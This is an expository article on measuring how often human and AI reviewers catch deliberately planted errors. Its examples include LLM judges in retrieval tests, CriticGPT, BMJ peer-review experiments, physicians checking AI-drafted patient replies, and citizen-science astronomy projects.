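Many AI systems answer questions from documents retrieved by a search, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) planted errors in those documents rather than in the answers. A language model picked one claim that the answer depended on and rewrote every passage that stated it. For a question about the basketball player Caitlin Clark, for example, the model changed a 48% rise in league attendance to 35%. Three models (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) answered from the altered passages. The same three then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told of the change.

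This design is useful because the error reaches the judge in fluent text that nobody has tampered with, but the experimenter can't be sure that it reaches the judge at all. Of 897 answers, 437 repeated the false claim and 53 gave both the false and the original version. Another 144 refused or reported too little evidence, 19 pointed out that the evidence conflicted, and 222 bypassed the claim or were unusable. The remaining 22 gave the original value, perhaps from the model's memory.

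GPT-5.4 therefore labeled each answer by whether it adopted the planted claim. On the answers that simply repeated the claim, the judges flagged it in 1,025 of 1,212 verdicts, a recall of 85%. The study's main purpose was to test whether judges are more lenient toward answers from their own model. Comparing judges on the same answer, Selvam and Ghosh found that a model's recall on its own answers was 0.5 points lower than that of the other two, with an interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

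The judges raised 209 apparent false alarms, which are flags on answers not recorded as adopting the planted claim. One person reviewed 25 of them and found none that was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, genuine error. In one, the answer credited an accounting rule to changes at the Securities and Exchange Commission, while the source credited another body. The reviewer also checked nine apparent misses and confirmed only six. These samples are small and deliberately chosen, so they can't be used to calculate corrected rates, but they show that an answer without the planted error can still contain other errors.

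### Showing both versions at once

A judge can also read a flawed document side by side with a copy without the flaw and say which is better. For example, two transcripts of a support conversation might be identical except that in one the assistant forgets an allergy the customer mentioned earlier, so the experimenter knows the judge should prefer the other.

Comparing a planted transcript with its clean copy is easier than ordinary review, because the difference between them shows the judge where to look. Real conversations come without a clean copy, so a high score on this task is weak evidence of recall. Having the judge score each transcript separately, as in the paired discrimination described earlier, removes the hint.

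| Design | Known for certain | Assumed | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated dataset | Every true and false value | The errors and the clean data resemble real ones | Recall, false-alarm rate and precision within the generated data |
| Edited document | What changed and where | The change is a real error and the original was sound | Recall on that kind of error, by comparison with the clean twin |
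| False claim in the source | What the source said before and after | The labels for adoption are right | How often writers adopt the claim, and recall on answers that do |
| Both versions side by side | Which version has the edit | The edited version is worse overall | Share of pairs judged correctly |

An experimenter can also plant a pattern that is visible only across many documents, which requires a different kind of check.

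### Checking the items before the test

The most basic check is whether the planted item is really wrong. Selvam and Ghosh put each rewrite through five tests:

- the new value is the right kind of thing and fits the grammar;
- the change would alter a faithful answer;
- all the rewritten passages support the new claim;
- no trace of the old value remains in them;
- the original passages contradict the new claim.

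Of the 300 rewrites in the final pool, 275 passed all five tests, and the main results use only those. The third and fourth tests matter because a document can state the same fact in several places. The model had to rewrite three passages per question on average, and 14 in one case. Deleting a fact to create an omission raises the same problem, since the fact may still appear elsewhere in the text.

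A planted change can also be too small to count as an error. Manoj and colleagues discard corruptions of less than about 5%, because nobody could tell them apart from measurement error. If a tenth of the planted items were this small, a perfect reviewer would ignore them and score a recall of 90%.

Selvam and Ghosh checked their data with a language model and an automatic search for leaked values. A model that misses a leftover fact may have the same blind spots as the judges being tested, so people should also inspect a random sample. If they find no defects in 59 items, they can be 95% confident that the defect rate is no higher than 5%.

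Edits can leave visible traces that affect a judge's verdict. Deleting the last quarter of a solution leaves a break before the final answer, and the judges may have reacted to that break instead of the missing steps. Taşaltı and colleagues therefore treat the 3-to-8-point drop in acceptance as an upper limit on the effect of the missing steps. Their changed numbers are harder to spot because each looks similar to the original, such as 84 for 48. When a language model makes the edits, the experimenter can also have it rephrase some error-free passages without changing their meaning. If a judge flags those more often than untouched passages, it is partly detecting the editor's style.

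The original document may already contain errors before one is planted. Taşaltı and colleagues selected solutions with correct final answers, but bad reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, so the judges may have been right to reject some of the unedited solutions. Comparing each edited solution with its unedited version removes most of this problem. Without that comparison, a judge that rejects a document because of an existing error gets credit for finding the planted one.

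The density of planted errors also affects the results. Litvak's ten errors per paper give more data for the money than one per paper, but they also make the papers unusually bad, and a person who finds three blunders on the first page will read the rest differently. In the CoT-Pass@k audit, four of every five solutions were corrupt. That would alert a human reviewer, but an AI judge that reads each solution in a fresh session can't notice how many others are bad. Precision still depends on the share of items with errors, as the fall from 85% to 55% in the invented database shows, so a precision figure from a test set with many errors doesn't carry over to a stream with few.

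Reviewers shouldn't know that they are being tested. The prompt is the most obvious way an AI judge could find out, and Taşaltı and colleagues used essentially the metric's original wording. That wording already tells the judge to go through the solution step by step and list its errors, so the judges missed the changed numbers even though they had been explicitly told to look for mistakes. Training data can also reveal the test, because a judge that has memorised a document may notice a changed number without checking anything. Recent material reduces that risk, and one of the audit's five problem sets came from a Turkish mathematics olympiad held in May 2026, after every model in the study had been released.

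Finally, the errors should range from easy to hard on a scale that doesn't depend on who catches them, such as how far the wrong answer is from the right one. When solutions consistently supported a wrong answer, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of them if that answer was within 1% of the right one, but only 26% if it was more than double the right one. Changed numbers in the middle of the reasoning went unnoticed whatever the size of the change, which suggests that the judges hardly checked them.

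In physics, the effect of a planted error can sometimes be measured in standard errors. Manoj and colleagues also planted ten single errors in published measurements of two crystals and checked them against equations that the true values must satisfy. A dropped decimal point put the numbers 17.9 standard errors away from the values the equations require. A 10% error put them only 0.9 away, below the threshold of 3. The check caught eight of the ten errors, missing the 10% error and one other.

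### Deciding whether a comment found the error

When a reviewer writes comments instead of a verdict, a person, rule or model must decide whether any comment refers to the planted error. This is called the matcher, and its mistakes directly affect the measured recall.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) faced this problem in testing a system that reviews scientific papers. The test used 115 papers from a collection by Dycke and Gurevych, each with one inserted logical error, and counted an error as found if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. ProReviewer found 27% of the errors and the best competing system 21%, or roughly 31 and 24 papers. In some cases ProReviewer had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. Counting these cases as misses is right for measuring what authors would read, but it understates what the system detected.

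Searching the comments for the planted words undercounts the errors that judges catch. In the Eval-Pair Matrix, when judges flagged an error, they cited an altered passage 94% to 98.5% of the time, depending on the judge and the writer. But the claim they named as wrong contained the planted value only 71% to 84% of the time, largely because they paraphrased. Most projects therefore use a language model to match comments to planted errors, though it can accept wrong matches or reject correct ones.

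Let R be the reviewer's true recall. Let a be the share of real catches that the matcher recognises, and b the share of misses that it wrongly credits as catches. The measured recall is then

M = R × a + (1 − R) × b.

If a matcher credits a = 90% of the errors a reviewer found and wrongly credits b = 5% of those the reviewer missed, a reviewer who finds 5% of the errors will appear to find 9%, and one who finds 80% will appear to find 73%. At a true recall of 30%, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, giving a measured recall of 30.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers true recall R from measured recall M, using a as the sensitivity and 1 − b as the specificity.

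Two matchers can agree equally well with human raters even though one understates a reviewer's recall and the other overstates it. Suppose a reviewer finds 60 of 200 planted errors, a recall of 30%. One matcher recognises 45 of the catches and counts no missed errors as caught, so it measures recall as 22.5%. Another recognises all 60 but also counts 17 missed errors as caught, so it measures recall as 38.5%. Both have a kappa of 0.81 against the truth, which most researchers would consider good.

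Someone has to check a sample of the comments the matcher rejected as well as those it accepted, because the matcher's precision (the share of its credited catches that are real) doesn't show how many real catches it missed. If a matcher reports a recall of 27% and nine in ten of its credited catches are real, then confirmed catches make up 24% of the planted errors. If it also credits only three quarters of the real catches, true recall is 32%.

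These errors can also distort a comparison between reviewers. Suppose two systems each find 20% of planted errors, and the matcher recognises 90% of real catches from both. The first system makes a few specific comments, and the matcher wrongly credits it with 2% of the errors it missed. The second makes many vague comments, and the matcher wrongly credits it with 10% of the errors it missed. Their measured recalls would be 20% and 26%, a gap about as wide as ProReviewer's lead. Nothing indicates that this happened in Fang and colleagues' study. One of the systems they tested, CycleReviewer, scored just 2%, so wrongly credited misses must have been rare for reviews like its own, but the rate could be higher for systems that comment more.

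Clean twins make it easy to estimate b for each system. The system reviews the unedited paper, and the matcher checks whether the review mentions the error planted in the edited version. The unedited paper doesn't contain that error, so any credit is accidental unless the original already had a similar flaw.

### Is planted truth only another human construction?

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth and could have constructed it differently. In one of their examples, a program that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was right 74% of the time. After the investigators merged these into five types, a newly trained version was right 92% of the time. Which set of labels is correct depends on what the map is for. They also note that people sometimes describe synthetic data as "perfect" or "known" truth because the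 experimenter controls it.

Much of this also applies to planted errors. Manoj and colleagues defined seven kinds of error, decided how common each was, and chose not to count deviations under 5%. Merging kinds of error can hide a blind spot, just as merging types of terrain hid the confusions between them. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that, under a narrower definition of the judge's task, some of the extra errors their judges found would be artefacts of the test.

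The objection doesn't affect the record of the edit. The edit changed the figure in the passage from 48% to 35%, and that remains true regardless of anyone's expertise or choice of categories. An ordinary reference list doesn't provide such a record.

The record of a planted change doesn't show whether the change matters. A judge that accepts a solution with one altered number has failed if its job was to verify every step, but it may have been right if its job was to say whether the method was sound. People have to decide whether each planted error matters, preferably by grading its seriousness before they see which errors the reviewers missed.

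## Controlled experiments on human reviewers

Medical journal editors have planted errors in papers since at least the 1990s to find out how many their peer reviewers catch. Peer reviewers are outside experts who read a paper before a journal decides whether to publish it. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether a short course improves reviewing at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal.

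The researchers took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and added nine major and five minor methodological errors to each paper. About 600 of the journal's reviewers agreed to take part. Two researchers separately counted the planted errors mentioned in each review, without knowing who had written it or whether that person had been trained. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

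In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues reported that, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%). The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 (30%) and 3.0 (33%).

Reviewers varied a good deal in how many errors they caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on predatory publishers and peer review, gives the standard deviation of the number caught in the first paper as 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, regardless of which others they caught. The excess implies a correlation of at least 0.12 between a reviewer's results on any two errors in the paper. Some reviewers were more skilled or more careful than others, or wrote longer reviews.

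### Which errors the reviewers missed

In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning people to the groups being compared. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. If about half of all reviewers caught it in the first paper, they caught on average only about 26% of the other eight major errors. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about a study's context as ones that editors should not expect reviewers to notice.

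Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, but several reviewers can still miss many errors. If 29% of reviewers catch an error, three reviewers picked at random will all miss it 36% of the time. If the nine major errors were equally hard to catch, three reviewers would together find 64% of them on average, or fewer than six. Since some were harder than others, the true figure is lower. If only 5% of reviewers catch an error, three reviewers will all miss it 86% of the time.

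These counts cover what reviewers wrote down, and some reviewers notice more than they write. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, has described an earlier experiment in which he inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in *Times Higher Education* (Greenhalgh and Wells) that she had been one of the 300. She had told the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to send a fuller list, but the editors never asked for it. She suspects that many reviewers did much the same, since three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper.

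Her objection is a good one and applies to any test that plants many errors in one document. Schroter and colleagues also acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection. But early stopping can't explain all the misses in the later experiment. The reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who did.

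Smith's maximum of five is also less striking than it sounds. A reviewer with an independent 25% chance of finding each of eight errors would find six or more only about once in 240 reviews, so among 300 such reviewers, about one would be expected to find that many.

### Whether training helps

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what the journal's editors wanted and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received a package of exercises based on the same materials, and a control group received nothing. Everyone still taking part got the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. The table gives the average number of major errors found, out of nine.

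| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more error out of nine than untrained reviewers. On the third, the difference fell to 0.7 errors for the package and 0.5 for the workshop, and neither was statistically significant after adjustment for the first review and for multiple comparisons. Schroter and colleagues conclude that there was no longer evidence of a benefit. This does not show that the benefit had disappeared, since both trained groups still found more errors.

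The gap closed mainly because the untrained group improved. The third paper may have been easier, or two rounds of practice may have helped. Everyone read the papers in the same order, so the data can't separate these explanations.

Of the participants who attended the training workshop and gave an opinion, 81% expected their reviews to improve, as did 82% of those who used the training package. Their reviews did improve, but they still missed about two thirds of the major errors.

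Even the modest gain is hard to interpret, because every paper in the trial was bad. Trained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper more often (92% with the package and 84% with the workshop, against 76% without training). They may have become better at telling bad papers from good ones (better discrimination, in signal detection theory) or just harsher (a lower threshold), and the trial can't distinguish the two. A harsher reviewer makes more complaints, and some of these will match planted errors. Sending some reviewers the original papers would have distinguished the two, as long as someone also checked whether their complaints were justified.

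Untrained reviewers found fewer than a quarter of the major errors in the second paper, yet three quarters of them recommended rejecting it, which the researchers considered the right decision. Reviewers who find two or three flaws each can be enough for a journal that only wants to keep bad papers out, but not for one that relies on them to get papers corrected before publication. They are also not enough for cleaning a dataset, because every error they fail to identify stays in the data.

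Later research has not found a much more effective kind of short training. Cochrane, which compiles systematic reviews of health research, reviewed ten studies with 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers were reported. Longer training might do more. Schroter and colleagues mention observational research linking extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews, although people who choose such training may already be more careful readers.

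### What reviewers expect to find

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) tested whether a paper's conclusion affects how many errors reviewers see in it. They prepared two versions of a paper on a randomised trial, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other no difference, and had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals assess the paper. According to *B – Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. They also gave its identical methods higher marks and detected more errors in the version that reported no difference.

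The versions differed only in the main finding, so the positive paper was no sounder. Reviewers seem to have read the methods less critically when they liked the result, or to have looked for flaws that could explain a disappointing one. Either way, a reviewer's recall for a given kind of error isn't fixed. Annotators might similarly find more errors in answers whose conclusions seem wrong. A test that plants errors only in implausible answers would then overestimate recall on plausible ones, where a missed error is more likely to do harm.

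People can also miss something because nobody asked them to look for it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that are sometimes cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 didn't see it, although an eye tracker showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at where it was.

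In the letter-search experiments, boxes got people to look at places they had skipped. Such boxes would probably not have helped the radiologists who missed the gorilla, because most of them had already looked where it was. They would have needed a different instruction, such as to report anything unusual.

The practical consequences are less certain. Radiologists aren't responsible for finding gorillas, and one who overlooks a gorilla may still notice an unexpected tumour, which looks much more like the things radiologists learn to recognise. The study also had only one planted object, in one scan. Four of the 24 radiologists noticed it, which gives a 95% interval of 5% to 37% for the share of radiologists in general who would. That interval doesn't apply to other unexpected things.

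For annotation, the study suggests planting a few errors that the guidelines don't mention. If the guidelines list factual mistakes and bad grammar, a planted error might be a patient's real name left in a record that should be anonymous. An annotator who misses it may just have been following the guidelines, in which case the manager should change the guidelines rather than retrain the annotator.

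### Physicians checking AI-drafted replies

Many primary care doctors in the United States now answer patients' online messages by editing a draft written by an AI system. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well they check such drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 drafts in a simulation, and four of the drafts contained errors. The errors were factual mistakes or harmful omissions, according to a summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

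The 20 physicians each received four erroneous drafts and missed two thirds of them on average. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so recall on each error was between 25% and 35%. Between 52 and 60 of the 80 erroneous replies would have reached patients with the error still in place.

Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one faulty reply. This mostly follows from the low recall. A physician who has a one-in-three chance of catching each error, independently of the others, would catch all four about once in 80 attempts, so most groups of 20 such physicians would include nobody who caught all four.

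Some physicians edited a draft and still left the error in. Epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of erroneous drafts were submitted unedited, which is seven to nine physicians per draft. Since at least 13 physicians failed to address each error adequately, at least four must have edited the draft without adequately addressing its error. A clinic that counted edits as a sign of careful checking would have given these physicians credit. It could learn more by planting an error and checking whether that error remains in the reply.

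### Whether people miss omissions more often

Fox and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. They infer that difficulty with omissions is characteristic of AI judges rather than of reviewing in general. The reported numbers fit the first claim, since recall was 25% to 35% on each draft and any difference in this sample therefore cannot be large. The numbers support the inference much more weakly.

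There were only four errors, and the difficulty of catching an omission depends heavily on what is missing. Chance could also hide a real difference. If five of 20 physicians catch one error and seven of 20 catch another, the 95% intervals for recall are 9% to 49% and 15% to 59%.

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) come to a different view in *For the record*, a review of 57 studies of AI documentation tools, mostly software that turns consultations into clinical notes. Drawing on the simulation studies in the review, they suggest that clinicians may find omissions particularly difficult to identify, because they have to recognise that something is absent.

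Both could be right, because the tasks differ. A physician who answers a patient's message has the question on the screen, so if the patient asks about two symptoms and the draft mentions one, the physician can see the gap. A doctor who checks a note on a consultation that ended half an hour ago has to remember what the patient said, or go back to the transcript. Four drafts are too few to show whether reviewers miss omissions more often than altered facts. To test that, an experimenter would need to delete and alter facts of similar importance in the same documents, and vary whether reviewers have the source in front of them.

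Fluent writing may also make errors harder to catch, though the evidence is indirect. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages did far worse. Speech recognisers often make mistakes that read strangely, such as a wrong word mid-sentence, while language models tend to make theirs in well-formed sentences. But the two studies also differed in their reviewers, documents and methods of counting errors. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter could plant the same wrong dose in a polished reply and a clumsy one, and randomly assign physicians to the two versions, as Emerson and colleagues did with the two results.

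### Inserted and natural bugs in code

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) compared people and AI models on the same errors. OpenAI paid contractors to judge ChatGPT's answers, and it worried that ChatGPT's code was becoming too good for them to spot the bugs. It trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. To create training and test data, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it in a review.

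The researchers then compared critiques written by contractors, by models, and by contractors working with CriticGPT. The models caught more bugs than the contractors did. Contractors with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist, which is a reason to keep people involved when false alarms matter.

CriticGPT had an advantage on inserted bugs, because it had been trained on bugs that the same kind of contractor had inserted in the same way. The researchers therefore also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made in ordinary use. On these, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons, so the models' advantage didn't depend entirely on artificial errors. But preference doesn't measure recall, since raters may favour a critique for being more detailed or better written.

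The natural bugs also included only those a contractor had noticed earlier, so the natural test leaves out any bug that every contractor missed. The inserted bugs don't have this limitation, although a contractor had to think of each one.

In a separate exercise, CriticGPT identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that contractors had rated as flawless. Most of the tasks didn't involve code, so they were outside the area CriticGPT had been trained for. Like any audit, the exercise showed that the raters had missed errors but didn't measure their recall.

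CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 generation of models, so its scores are now of historical interest, but its design is still useful because it gives people and models the same documents. Biro's physicians read short replies, while Fox's AI judges read clinical notes, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the material.

### How far the results apply to ordinary work

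Participants in a planted-error experiment may try more or less hard than usual. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study and didn't pay them. Some reviewers found the original articles while searching for related work and realised what had been done. A few of them assumed that a published paper must be good, while others guessed that someone had corrupted it and looked harder for errors. The researchers doubt that such effects were large enough to invalidate their conclusions. The comparison between trained and untrained groups is fairly safe, because both had the same reasons to change their effort, but the absolute recall of around 30% is less certain.

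Volunteers may also be better than average, so recall among all the *BMJ*'s reviewers may have been lower. Of the 1,256 reviewers the *BMJ* team assessed, 48% were eligible and agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the averages for the second and third papers come from a somewhat stronger group.

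The number of errors per document also matters. Reviewers for the *BMJ* don't normally receive papers with nine major errors, and few doctors would keep using a drafting tool that got four replies in 18 wrong. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, so recall in ordinary work could be lower. On the other hand, reviewers may stop looking after finding three of nine errors, which would lower recall in the experiment but not in a paper with only one error.

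Having many reviewers does not make up for having few errors. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each of the *BMJ* papers. Even with 418 reviewers, the margin of error on average recall for the first paper is only about 2 percentage points either way, but that margin applies only to other reviewers checking for the same nine errors. If the share of reviewers who catch an error varies from one error to the next with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average for nine different errors of the same general kind could easily be 10 points higher or lower. For Biro's four errors, the corresponding margin would be about 15 points, however many physicians took part.

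The experimenters also decide which errors to plant, and so what counts as good reviewing. Greenhalgh complains that the *BMJ* treated peer review as a technical task of spotting errors, when she sees it as a scholarly one of interpretation and judgement. A reviewer who explains why a trial was designed to answer the wrong question gets no credit for this useful point if nobody planted that fault. This is a fair criticism of using planted errors to rank reviewers, but it is less damaging when the aim is to find out whether reviewers miss a particular kind of error. If a planted flaw in randomisation would invalidate a trial, an editor needs to know that half of the reviewers don't mention it, even if their reviews are otherwise excellent.

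## Planted items inside real labelling and screening work

The *BMJ*'s reviewers and Biro's physicians knew they were taking part in a study. An organisation can avoid this by mixing planted items into ordinary work, as SAGE's engineers did with simulated aircraft. Two astronomy projects did the same with volunteers and published detailed results.

### Planted planets

The Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars about every half hour. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, so regular dips suggest an orbiting planet. Software searched the data for them, and Kepler's scientists checked what it found. To see what this process missed, the website Planet Hunters asked volunteers to look at graphs of each star's brightness and mark any dips. In *Planet Hunters*, Schwamb, Lintott and colleagues (2012) analysed the first 33.5 days of data, which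 more than 24,000 volunteers had examined.

The researchers also made 6,494 graphs with artificial planets. For each one, they took a real star's graph and subtracted the light that a planet of a chosen size and orbit would block. Volunteers learned that a graph was artificial only after they had submitted their answer. An artificial planet counted as found if its graph passed a weighted vote and a second look by a smaller group of volunteers, the same steps used for real graphs. For comparison, the researchers used 330 real planet candidates that Kepler's scientists had already identified.

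| Planet's radius (Earth = 1) | Planted planets found | Real candidates found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 729 of 1,799 (41%) | 29 of 144 (20%) |
| 3 to 4 | 896 of 1,198 (75%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| 4 to 15 | 3,071 of 3,497 (88%) | 108 of 139 (78%) |

Recall depended much less on the length of the orbit than on the planet's size. For planted planets in the largest size group, recall was 95% for orbits under two days and between 83% and 89% for longer ones. In the smallest size group, it was around 40% whatever the orbit.

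Volunteers found planted planets of 2 to 3 Earth radii twice as often as real ones, mainly because the planted planets tended to be larger. As in the financial reports, the planted mix differed from the natural one, with planted planets spread evenly across this size range and most real ones near the small end. Larger planets cause deeper dips in a star's brightness. Around the same star, a planet of 3 Earth radii produces a dip 2.25 times as deep as one of 2, because depth increases with the square of the planet's radius. When Schwamb and colleagues compared planted and real dips of equal depth, the difference in recall was no longer statistically significant, though with only 29 real planets found, some difference could remain.

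The researchers wanted to judge how complete the Kepler scientists' list was. After removing known planets and known false alarms, they had 75 graphs left. They rejected 68 on inspection, and an improved version of Kepler's software had meanwhile found the other seven, so the volunteers had nothing to add to the updated list. If the volunteers' recall on large planets was 85% and the list lacked two of them, the volunteers would have overlooked both only about 2% of the time. Schwamb and colleagues conclude that the list was nearly complete for planets of at least 4 Earth radii. This assumes that planets the software missed were as visible to volunteers as the planted ones. The argument is much weaker for small planets. If ten were missing, volunteers with 20% recall would overlook all of them about one time in nine.

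Planted planets also affected how much each volunteer's vote counted. Everyone started with a weight of 1. Volunteers gained weight for marking planted dips and lost some for marking none, especially if most others had found one in the same graph. But only 26% of registered volunteers ever saw an artificial graph, and half of those saw two or fewer. The researchers then adjusted everyone's weight according to how often they agreed with the weighted majority. This second step has the weakness of all agreement measures, since the only volunteer to notice a faint planet loses weight for it.

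### Planted gravitational lenses

A gravitational lens is a galaxy, or a group of galaxies, whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object, making it appear as an arc or as several images. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which about 37,000 volunteers searched 430,000 images of the sky for such lenses. The researchers expected about 90 lenses, or roughly one in every 5,000 images.

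The researchers planted real images with a simulated lens added and real images in which experts had found no lens. At first, two in five images were planted, half with a lens and half without. The share fell to one in ten as a volunteer gained experience, and the researchers kept it there so that volunteers would stay alert. After each planted image, volunteers saw a message telling them whether their answer was right.

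From these answers, the software estimated each volunteer's recall r (the share of simulated lenses they marked) and specificity s (the share of empty images they left unmarked). Both started at 0.5, at which a vote carries no information. The software also gave each survey image a starting probability of 0.0002 of containing a lens. When a volunteer marked something in the image, Bayes' theorem changed the probability from p to

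p′ = pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − s)].

When a volunteer marked nothing, it became

p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s].

The rule is simpler in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p). A mark multiplies the odds by r/(1 − s), and no mark multiplies them by (1 − r)/s. If r and s are both 0.9, each mark multiplies the odds by nine and each blank answer divides them by nine. An image counted as a likely lens once its probability reached 95%, and the website stopped showing it if the probability fell below one in ten million. With volunteers this accurate, a new image would need six marks in a row to count as a likely lens, and four blank answers in a row would remove it. If r and s were only 0.6, it would need 29 marks in a row to count as a likely lens. In practice, most images needed around ten votes.

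With this rule, volunteers found 94% of about 5,700 simulated lenses in the first round. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis assigning every volunteer the same fixed skill, recall stayed below 80% whatever limit they set. The planted lenses therefore improved the search as well as measuring its recall.

Recall was much lower on real lenses. *Space Warps II* (More, Verma and colleagues, 2015) reports that volunteers found 39 (66%) of the 59 lenses that two computer programs had found earlier in the same part of the sky. Even this figure may slightly overstate their recall, because the project's discussion forum labelled those images as known candidates and volunteers could read it before answering.

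The volunteers mostly missed faint lenses whose images lay close to the galaxy in front. One of the programs subtracts that galaxy's light before searching, but volunteers never saw images treated this way. The researchers had also left such lenses out of the planted set. They wanted the simulated lenses to teach newcomers what to look for, so they discarded those that would be hard to spot. That makes sense for teaching, but it means the 94% applies only to fairly visible lenses. A project that uses planted items for both teaching and measurement should report recall on a separate set that includes the hard cases.

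A later Space Warps project, launched in 2018, used both easy and hard simulated lenses, according to *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI) (2020)*. About 90% of the easy ones ended up with a probability above one half, but only a third of the hard ones did. The project also planted 52 real, previously known lenses. Volunteers found 49 of them, and the three they missed were all hard.

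The empty images in the first project had a similar weakness. Experts had excluded anything that could be mistaken for a lens, such as a spiral galaxy or a pair of blue stars. From the results on planted images, Marshall and colleagues estimated that 15% of the images passing the first round would contain a lens. With 90 lenses in the survey, the list would then have had fewer than 600 images. It had 3,381, so the true share was probably far lower. The researchers had expected some lookalikes to get through. They also had only 450 planted empty images, so each false alarm among them corresponds to about 950 in the whole survey.

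### Airport screening and paid labelling

Airports use threat image projection, in which software takes an image of a weapon or bomb from a library and adds it to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag. A message then reveals that the threat was artificial, and the system records whether the screener caught it. This measures recall under normal working conditions, including fatigue and queues, but only for threats in the image library.

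A screener who has seen the same pistol at the same angle many times may recognise the picture without searching the bag. An artificial object may also look too sharp, or appear where no real object could be. Supervisors can check for memorisation by comparing a screener's detection rate on new images with the rate on repeated ones. If only the rate on repeated images rises over the months, the screener is probably memorising them.

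The astronomers had similar worries. Planet Hunters showed its artificial graphs mainly alongside newer data, which had gaps that the artificial graphs lacked. An experienced volunteer could have guessed that a graph without gaps was a test and searched it more carefully. Schwamb and colleagues think this made little difference, partly because few volunteers saw enough graphs to notice. They also checked the real planets that volunteers had examined before the newer data arrived, and found similar recall. The Space Warps researchers estimated from volunteers' comments that about 5% of their simulated lenses looked unrealistic. Some had images too far apart for a galaxy of that brightness.

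Companies that pay people online to label data often hide test questions among the ordinary ones and remove workers who get too many wrong. This catches people who click at random, but it is a crude way to rank everyone else. If workers must get at least eight of ten test questions right, someone with a true accuracy of 70% will pass 38% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 90% will fail 7% of the time.

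A company can learn more from test questions if it compares results by question as well as by worker. A question that nearly everyone gets wrong may be badly written, or it may test something workers tend to miss. The company should have someone check the answer before deleting such a question, because deleting them all to keep workers happy would also remove the evidence of what workers miss. The pool of questions also has to be large, since workers can memorise a small one or share the answers.

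Some projects instead plant repeated items, which test whether workers are consistent. In *CRACKS* (2024), Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues hired 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to trace geological faults in images of rock beneath the North Sea. The researchers showed two out of every 20 images three times without telling the workers. They paid bonuses to workers who traced the faults the same way each time.

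This rewards care but can't measure recall, because a worker who misses the same faint faults in all three showings still earns the full bonus. Prabhushankar and colleagues acknowledge that consistent labels may still be biased.

### When the thing being looked for is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (*Nature*, 2005). A test that plants many targets can therefore overstate recall in everyday work, even if the planted targets are as hard to see as real ones.

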